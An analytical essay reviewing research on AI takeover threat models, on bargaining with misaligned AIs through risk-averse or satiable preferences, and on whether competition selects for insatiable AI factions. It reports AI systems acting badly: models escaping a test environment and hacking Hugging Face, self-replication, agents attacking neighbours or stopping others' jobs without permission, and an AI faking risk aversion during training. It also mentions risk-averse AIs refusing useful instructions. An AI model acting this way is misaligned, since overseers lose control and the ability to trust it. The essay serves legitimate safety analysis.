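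*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) considers a deal between humans and a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend. In the paper's example, the AI wants paperclips, values every unit of resources equally, and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. It would cooperate only if offered at least half of the universe. If it also thought there was only a 51% chance that humans would keep their promise, they would have to offer about 98%.

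They propose training AIs to be risk-averse in resources instead, with a utility function such as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income, and α is 0.01. Utility has a ceiling of 1, so this AI is satiable. Wealth of $100 gives it 0.63, $500 gives it 0.993, and the whole universe gives it 1.

A 50% chance of everything is therefore worth 0.5 to this AI. If it thinks it has a 51% chance of being paid, an offer of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x is about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that sum is equivalent to roughly 10 cents a day.

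In general, if the AI gives probability p to being paid and q to a successful takeover, the payment has to exceed

(1/α) × ln(p/(p − q)).

| Chance of being paid | Chance of a successful takeover | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1% | $2 |
| 90% | 50% | $81 |
| 51% | 50% | $394 |
| 50.1% | 50% | $622 |
| 50% | 50% | No payment is enough |

As the last row shows, humans can buy cooperation cheaply if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful takeover, and otherwise they can't buy it at all. The AI's exact degree of risk aversion matters much less. With α ten thousand times smaller, the AI is nearly indifferent to risk in bets of about $1,000, but an offer of roughly $3.94 million would still be enough. Spread over time, this is about $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think a highly capable AI could easily earn.

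Anna Salamon presented an earlier version of the idea, which she described as mostly Carl Shulman's, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*. She considered AIs that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, such an AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of everything. If reaching the maximum would take the whole universe, it prefers the 10% chance.

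In her third case, the maximum is far beyond what the universe could hold, so the AI's best hope may be that physics turns out to allow access to vastly more resources. It then wants to run experiments. Owning a trillion times more of the universe doesn't make those experiments a trillion times more likely to succeed, so the AI might bargain like one with a small appetite.

### How well would the bargain hold?

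Extremely powerful AIs are the exception, since they may be nearly certain of winning. Salamon made the same point, arguing that a deal is worth making only with AIs strong enough to be dangerous but not so strong that they are more likely to escape than to be paid. Thornley and MacAskill reply that weaker AIs will come first, and that humans could pay them to reveal their real goals and help make later AIs safe.

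Trust is a harder problem, because developers control almost everything an AI sees and often make it fake offers in tests. Thornley and MacAskill recommend actually paying AIs, starting now, to build a record of kept promises. Small promises are also easier to believe than large ones, since an AI might reasonably doubt that humans would hand over half the universe but believe that they would pay ten cents a day.

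If a third party tries to outbid the AI's developers, the AI will care more about whether the offer is credible than how big it is. If it thinks it has a 51% chance of receiving $394 from its developers and at most a 50% chance of being paid by the third party, it will turn the third party down, even if the third party offers the universe.

Too much risk aversion also causes problems. An AI with a much higher α would rather steal $10 with 99% certainty than wait for a 51% chance of $394. An AI this risk-averse about human welfare might refuse a useful instruction because following it would slightly raise the risk of a terrible outcome.

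The greatest doubt is whether training would produce the right preferences. Developers can offer an AI bets worth thousands of dollars, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. Thornley and MacAskill report initial experiments in which the risk aversion language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. But those choices were presumably hypothetical, and an ambitious AI that understood the purpose of the training could pretend to be risk-averse until it had a real opportunity.

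Even if everything works, the same preferences would make such an AI a poor competitor. In the earlier betting example, with even money and a 60% chance of winning, it would stake about $20 whether it owned a thousand dollars or a billion. If the utility function applied to yearly spending, a perfectly patient AI following Ramsey's rule would save exactly $100 a year, however rich it became. Thornley and MacAskill count this reluctance to invest as a safety advantage, because such an AI could hardly take control slowly by saving its wages. In the selection argument, the same reluctance makes the factions that are easiest to make peace with among the easiest to outgrow.

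### Satisfying what is cheap

Thornley and MacAskill want to train risk aversion into AIs. Redwood Research instead suggests satisfying the unintended wants an AI already has, where they take little to satisfy. It compares these wants to hunger. A hungry person may lie or steal for food, but nobody regards hunger as wicked, and most societies find it easier to make sure that people can eat without stealing.

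Developers would offer an AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent, then pay that amount on every task unless they caught it undermining their control. An AI that had what it wanted would have less to gain from rebellion and be harder for an enemy to bribe. It might also do more honest work on tasks people can't easily check, since it would no longer need to impress the grader.

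Redwood acknowledges that the method has limits. It doesn't protect against ambitious goals that the AI keeps hidden, and it won't work once AIs are vastly more powerful than people. An AI that doubts the promise may still rebel. A satisfied AI might also get lazy, and training it to work hard again could leave it wanting more than developers can easily give. There is also a political risk, since feeding people who fundamentally oppose a government gives them more time and energy to organise against it.

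Redwood's main hope therefore applies to a limited period in which AIs are mostly helpful and not yet able to take over. It does not offer a way for factions to coexist for centuries.

### Allies that stop growing

Humans might be able to ally with satiable AI factions against insatiable ones, and the satiable factions seem likely to ask for little in return. A faction that wants only one city might join any alliance that reliably protects that city, and it would have no reason to demand half of the winnings.

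But the limited goals that make a satiable faction easy to win as an ally may also make it stop growing. Suppose an insatiable faction holds 40% of all resources and reinvests 90% of its output. Humans and a satiable faction hold 30% each, the humans reinvest 60%, and resources return 20% a year. If the satiable faction stops growing once the alliance has guaranteed its city, the insatiable faction overtakes the alliance in about 3.6 years. If the satiable faction reinvests 60%, this takes about 6.8 years, and if it reinvests 90%, about 18 years. The alliance stays ahead permanently only if the humans also reinvest as much as their rival.

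The humans could make protection conditional on continued growth, or the satiable faction could hand over the resources it doesn't need. If its city takes 1% of the total, it could transfer its other 29% to the humans and lose nothing it wants. The humans would then have 59% against the rival's 40%, and could keep that lead by reinvesting 90%. But the satiable faction would give up nearly all its power to punish the humans if they broke their promise.

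The satiable faction would do this only if it trusted the humans more than its own strength. The insatiable faction can make a competing offer, because it would give up almost nothing by sparing one city. Both offers are tiny compared with what is at stake, so the satiable faction should choose whichever side is more likely to be able and willing to protect the city decades later. A human record of keeping promises to AIs could be decisive, but only if the humans also look likely to win. If the insatiable faction is growing faster and has kept its own promises, a cautious ally of the humans may well change sides.

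## Would AI factions be sorted by selection on their goals?

Compound growth can sort factions by their goals only if the factions have different goals, keep them, and grow at different rates for long enough. These conditions resemble the three that the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection in 1970: the members of a population differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some types leave more offspring than others. Lewontin's conditions don't mention genes, so people have also applied them to languages, companies and, more recently, AI.

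An equation by George Price, an American who worked on evolution in the same years, shows how the conditions fit together. Give every faction an appetite z, from 0 for a faction that is content with one city to 1 for a faction that always wants more. Let z̄ be the average appetite, counting each faction in proportion to its resources. Then

dz̄/dt = Cov(g, z) + E(dz/dt).

Cov(g, z) is the covariance between growth and appetite, which is positive if factions with larger appetites grow faster. E(dz/dt) is the average rate of change in appetite within factions. For two factions that never change their goals, this equation reduces to the share equation.

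Perfect copying of goals makes E(dz/dt) zero. No new kinds of faction then appear, but the existing ones can still grow at different rates, so a faction that copies its goals perfectly can still lose nearly all its share. Imperfect copying can help or hurt insatiable factions. Suppose an insatiable faction grows 6 percentage points a year faster than a satiable one, but every year 1% of its resources pass to members whose goals have become satiable. This drift holds the insatiable faction's share at 83%.

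With only a few factions, luck matters too. Wars, discoveries and accidents might easily change the relative size of two factions by 20% in a typical year. If two factions start out equal in size and one grows 6 percentage points a year faster, the faster one needs about 11 years to have an 84% chance of being ahead. With an advantage of 1 point, it needs about 400 years.

### Breeding and blind selection

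Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the fullest case that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that there will be many kinds of AI because armies, companies and private users want different things from it. New systems will resemble old ones because developers modify existing systems, or at least reuse their data and designs. Some designs will also spread much further than others.

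Hendrycks expects competition to favour AIs with few scruples. One company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has all the law-abiding AI's options plus illegal ones, so it does better whenever breaking the law is advantageous. An AI that is hard to switch off also stays in use longer. The effect of selection depends on the number of generations, and AIs could pass through a great many in one human lifetime.

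He calls the resulting AIs selfish, meaning only that they spread at the expense of others, whatever their intentions. An AI can do this without having an insatiable goal. A chatbot can spread this way because millions of people find it useful, even if it has no goals and its copies own nothing.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development could meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or stop those dogs from breeding, and many breeds have become meek as a result. Other breeders selected for aggression and produced fighting dogs. On this view, the traits that spread depend on who controls reproduction and what they want. Boudry repeats the point in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). So far, people decide which AI systems to build, release and withdraw.

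Competition between breeders needn't make their products dangerous either. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aircraft and engineers understand it less well. They also agree with Hendrycks that blind selection would take over if AIs began copying themselves without supervision and competing for computers and money, and they think the result could be gravely dangerous.

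A faction controls its own resources, so it is already in something like that position. The comparison with breeding is therefore mainly a guide to which goals factions would start with. Boudry and Friederich reply that highly intelligent AIs would plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That is plausible within a faction, but even a faction that designs its successors carefully cannot control how fast its rivals grow.

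Factions may also grow without reproducing. Boudry and Friederich count empires that grow this way as a marginal case of natural selection. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve even if its members never reproduce. Whether such growth counts as natural selection matters little to the question of who holds power, because Price's equation applies to growth as well as to births.

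### How far can people trust the breeders?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment, and they worry about both. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they will miss rare failures. If an AI does something disastrous once in a million tasks, ten thousand tests have about a 1% chance of revealing it, but a billion tasks in ordinary use would lead to about a thousand disasters. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there.

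In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He thinks today's AI systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them, and would wait forever if nobody asked them anything. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

His description suits a chatbot better than an agent that works alone for days. One of his readers objected that OpenAI models had recently broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), the goal in that incident was to solve a security task. The incident is therefore evidence that AIs will take resources that help with a task, as Omohundro predicted, but not that these models would have kept taking more once the task was done.

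### What developers and customers select for

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats each trained model as an organism, its benchmark scores as fitness, and the training of its successor as reproduction. On this description, developers select for ability, and a model's benchmark scores don't depend on what it would do with extra computing power.

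Customers also care about price. An agent that kept renting servers after finishing a job would run up a bill, and its owner would probably replace it. So the most direct selection pressures on AI systems today seem to work against insatiable goals.

The owners of AIs face different pressures. A company that tells its AI to raise profits every quarter has given it a task with no natural end, and may well prefer an AI that never decides it has done enough. The insatiable faction here is the company, and the AI is its tool. If such an AI later gained control of the company's assets, it might keep trying to raise profits.

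Appetite could also spread as a side effect of selection for something else. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Twenty agents multiplied and subtracted five-digit numbers. All of them ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, mistakes carried no penalty, but every token of output (a word or part of a word) cost 1 unit. Agents with altered copies of successful prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. No agent learned the rules or its own results.

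Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that punished mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% and average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. The model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so selection for brevity also produced errors, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. One surviving prompt described its agent as "a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for tokens, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder. That never happened in ten other runs where the researchers removed agents at random.

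Selection worked so quickly because it was harsh. An agent that wrote 309 tokens a round lost 209 units each time and went bankrupt in its fifth round. The experiment also tested only one model on one kind of task, and its agents had nothing to invest in.

If persistence on long tasks tended to come with a desire for more computing power, customers who paid for persistence would get both. The experiment gives no reason to expect that particular link, but it does show that buyers' preferences alone aren't enough to predict which traits they will get.

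### Can goals survive for a million years?

Human traditions change because people die, forget and disagree with their parents. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) argues that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and to build institutions to pursue them for millions or even trillions of years.

Part of their argument rests on error correction. Suppose the description of a faction's goals takes up a billion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each day. If the faction keeps three copies and corrects them by majority vote every day, about one wrong bit a year gets through. If it keeps nine, the chance of even one error in a billion years is about one in 22 million. This assumes the copies fail independently, but a bug in the software that counts the votes could corrupt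 all nine at once.

A faction can preserve the description of its goal and still not know how to apply it. For example, a faction that wants its city to run well may have to decide whether the city still exists after its people have moved into computers. Finnveden and colleagues suggest preserving whole minds, either human ones copied into software or specially designed AIs, which could judge new situations. Their examples of what such a system might protect include democratic decisions, a ban on certain weapons and reverence for a particular religion.

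Finnveden and colleagues also discuss what could still go wrong: foreign intervention, internal rebellion, natural disasters, and technical or social changes that favour new values. A faction in a race constantly faces foreign intervention. Error correction would not protect a small faction's goal from a large neighbour that decided to destroy every copy of it.

Today's language models also do not store their goals in a separate file. Whatever goals a model has depend on billions of numbers, which developers can copy exactly. But training changes those numbers, and a more capable successor may have entirely different ones. A faction can keep its goals fixed by never changing the system that holds them, but it must then find another way to keep up with its rivals' technology.

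### Does competition keep changing values?

People who expect goals to settle early usually rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, under which competition would not affect which goals survive. But as Carlsmith pointed out, a faction that cares what its successors want has to spend resources checking them.

In a simple example, a better AI design appears every five years and adds 2 percentage points to yearly growth. A careful faction spends two years making sure each new design shares its goals before adopting it. A reckless faction adopts each design at once, with a 10% chance each time that its goals change. With every design, the careful faction shrinks by about 4% relative to the reckless one. After 17 designs, or 85 years, the reckless faction is about twice as large, but there is only about a one-in-six chance that it still has its original goals.

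By its own standards, the careful faction made the right choice, since doubling its resources would not make up for having only a one-in-six chance of using them as intended. But a faction whose goals nobody chose now holds more of the world's power. The result depends heavily on how long checking takes. If it took two months instead of two years, the careful faction would be only about 6% smaller than its rival after 85 years.

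This pressure disadvantages paperclip maximisers as much as satiable factions. A maximiser wants successors that also care about paperclips, so it has to check them as thoroughly as the one-city faction does. The faction with the loosest requirements for its successors gains, and it may be hard to tell apart from a pure expander.

Competition can also turn means into ends. People like sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, and they still like it when it makes them ill. Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* that human values in general are products of Malthusian competition and less arbitrary than people often suppose. Similarly, if acquiring money or computers helps with thousands of different training tasks, an AI may come to want them for their own sake, which fits the steady pressure towards pure expansion that Carlsmith describes.

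Boudry doubts that AIs will acquire drives like those of animals, because he thinks such drives come from selection over millions of generations. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training methods, not on whole systems that struggle to survive. This is a good objection to treating today's models like wild animals. But training can change a model's behaviour within weeks, and a faction that kept retraining itself to beat its rivals might change its goals long before any of them outgrew it.

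### Experiments with competing agents

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to measuring appetite. The researchers placed agents on a grid with patches of energy. An agent used 2 units of energy for each step it moved, 1 for staying put and 150 for producing a new agent. Nobody told the agents to survive or multiply, yet in one version of the experiment, agents running on GPT-4o-mini multiplied exponentially. Running them all became so expensive that the researchers tested only one model in this version.

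In another version, capped at 60 agents, models differed in a way that looks a little like satiable and insatiable goals. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini stayed in the rich patches once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached the cap. Agents running on GPT-4o kept roaming, although moving used twice as much energy as staying put. But roaming isn't the same as reinvesting, and the cap had removed the main use for extra energy.

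Masumori and Ikegami also placed two agents side by side with little energy and no way to find more. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour in 83% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared its energy in 83%. When the prompt presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%. All the published rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only a few trials per model. Even so, the results show that a small change of wording can alter how aggressively a model takes resources, and selection has little effect on a trait that changes that easily.

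Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, varied how much food sixteen agents needed each turn to stay alive. The agents made 11 or 12 trades when they needed little food, 29 when they needed a moderate amount and 8 when they needed a lot. Pasichnyk concludes that moderate scarcity is best for cooperation. But the game with the highest food requirement ended after 20 turns and the moderate one lasted 60, so the agents traded almost as often per turn in both. Most settings had only one run, and agents inherited nothing from earlier games. The experiment shows how one older model responds to food scarcity, but not which goals would spread.

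Newer models have sometimes taken less than was available. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete eight jobs between them. Without help, groups running on a model called Sol completed an average of 6, and groups running on Gemini about 5. Both averages rose to 7.25 when each agent received a different number in its prompt, but giving all nine the same number didn't help. The groups therefore seem to have fallen short because similar agents made the same choice and got in one another's way. A faction of identical copies might waste opportunities for the same reason, however much it wanted to acquire.

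In one of their experiments, Paliskara and colleagues gave each of up to sixteen imaginary researchers an agent. The agents ran jobs overnight on a shared computing budget too small for all of them. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose members could talk to one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent working for everyone achieved 64%. Participation fell as teams grew. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents did something in teams of four, but only 10% in teams of sixteen.

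GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 agents never did. If such differences persisted in AIs that controlled their own resources, selection would have plenty of variation to act on. But these agents were serving users and could not keep what they gained or use it to grow.

None of these experiments lets agents with satiable and insatiable goals reinvest their gains and pass on their goals. A direct test would give copies of the same model a goal either with or without a ceiling, let them choose how much to invest, and track each goal's share over many generations. It would also need a comparison without selection, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' study, to detect goals that change on their own. Expense is an obstacle. One run of all 74 scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues plan to publish uses about 3.4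 billion tokens with a team of Opus 5 agents.

### Would a takeover or a deal come first?

Compound growth takes time, and other events could settle who holds power first. In the earlier example, the faction that starts with 1% of all resources needs about 77 years at a 20% return to catch up with its rival. Suppose that each year there is some chance of a takeover that permanently ends the race, and that each faction's chance of being the one that takes over equals its share of resources at the time.

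| Yearly chance of a takeover | Chance that the race lasts 77 years | Chance that the faction starting with 1% takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46% | 48% |
| 2% | 21% | 26% |
| 5% | 2% | 6% |

If both factions grew at the same rate, the last column would be 1% throughout. Faster growth therefore helps even if the race ends early, but with a 5% yearly risk it usually doesn't help enough for the small faction to win. The table overstates the small faction's chances if fighting is decisive, because a large faction's chance of winning is then greater than its share.

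A higher return shortens the race, but it might also make wars and deals more frequent. The race takes a little over fourteen doublings of the combined resources, whatever the return. If each doubling carried a 10% risk of a takeover, the race would have about a 22% chance of lasting until the two factions were level.

Takeovers can also select for goals. A satiable faction that feels safe has little to gain by attacking, whereas an insatiable one that isn't too cautious may gamble on winning everything. So the factions that attempt takeovers are likely to be less satiable than average, even if they have never outgrown their rivals. A winner that then built institutions like those Finnveden and colleagues describe could stay in power and pursue the same goals for millions of years without further competition.

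A settlement that permanently divided resources according to the factions' present strength would instead keep a small pure expander small, provided the others could enforce it. The others therefore have good reason to settle soon, though the expander would rather wait.

A merger might leave nearly all resources serving the insatiable goal without any selection. Suppose the one-city and many-cities factions are equally strong and agree to build a joint successor that serves both goals. The successor could use 1% of their combined resources to protect the one city forever and the other 99% to build more cities. The one-city faction would have what it wants, and the many-cities faction would have almost twice what it started with. An observer who saw only the result might mistakenly conclude that the many-cities faction had won by growing faster.
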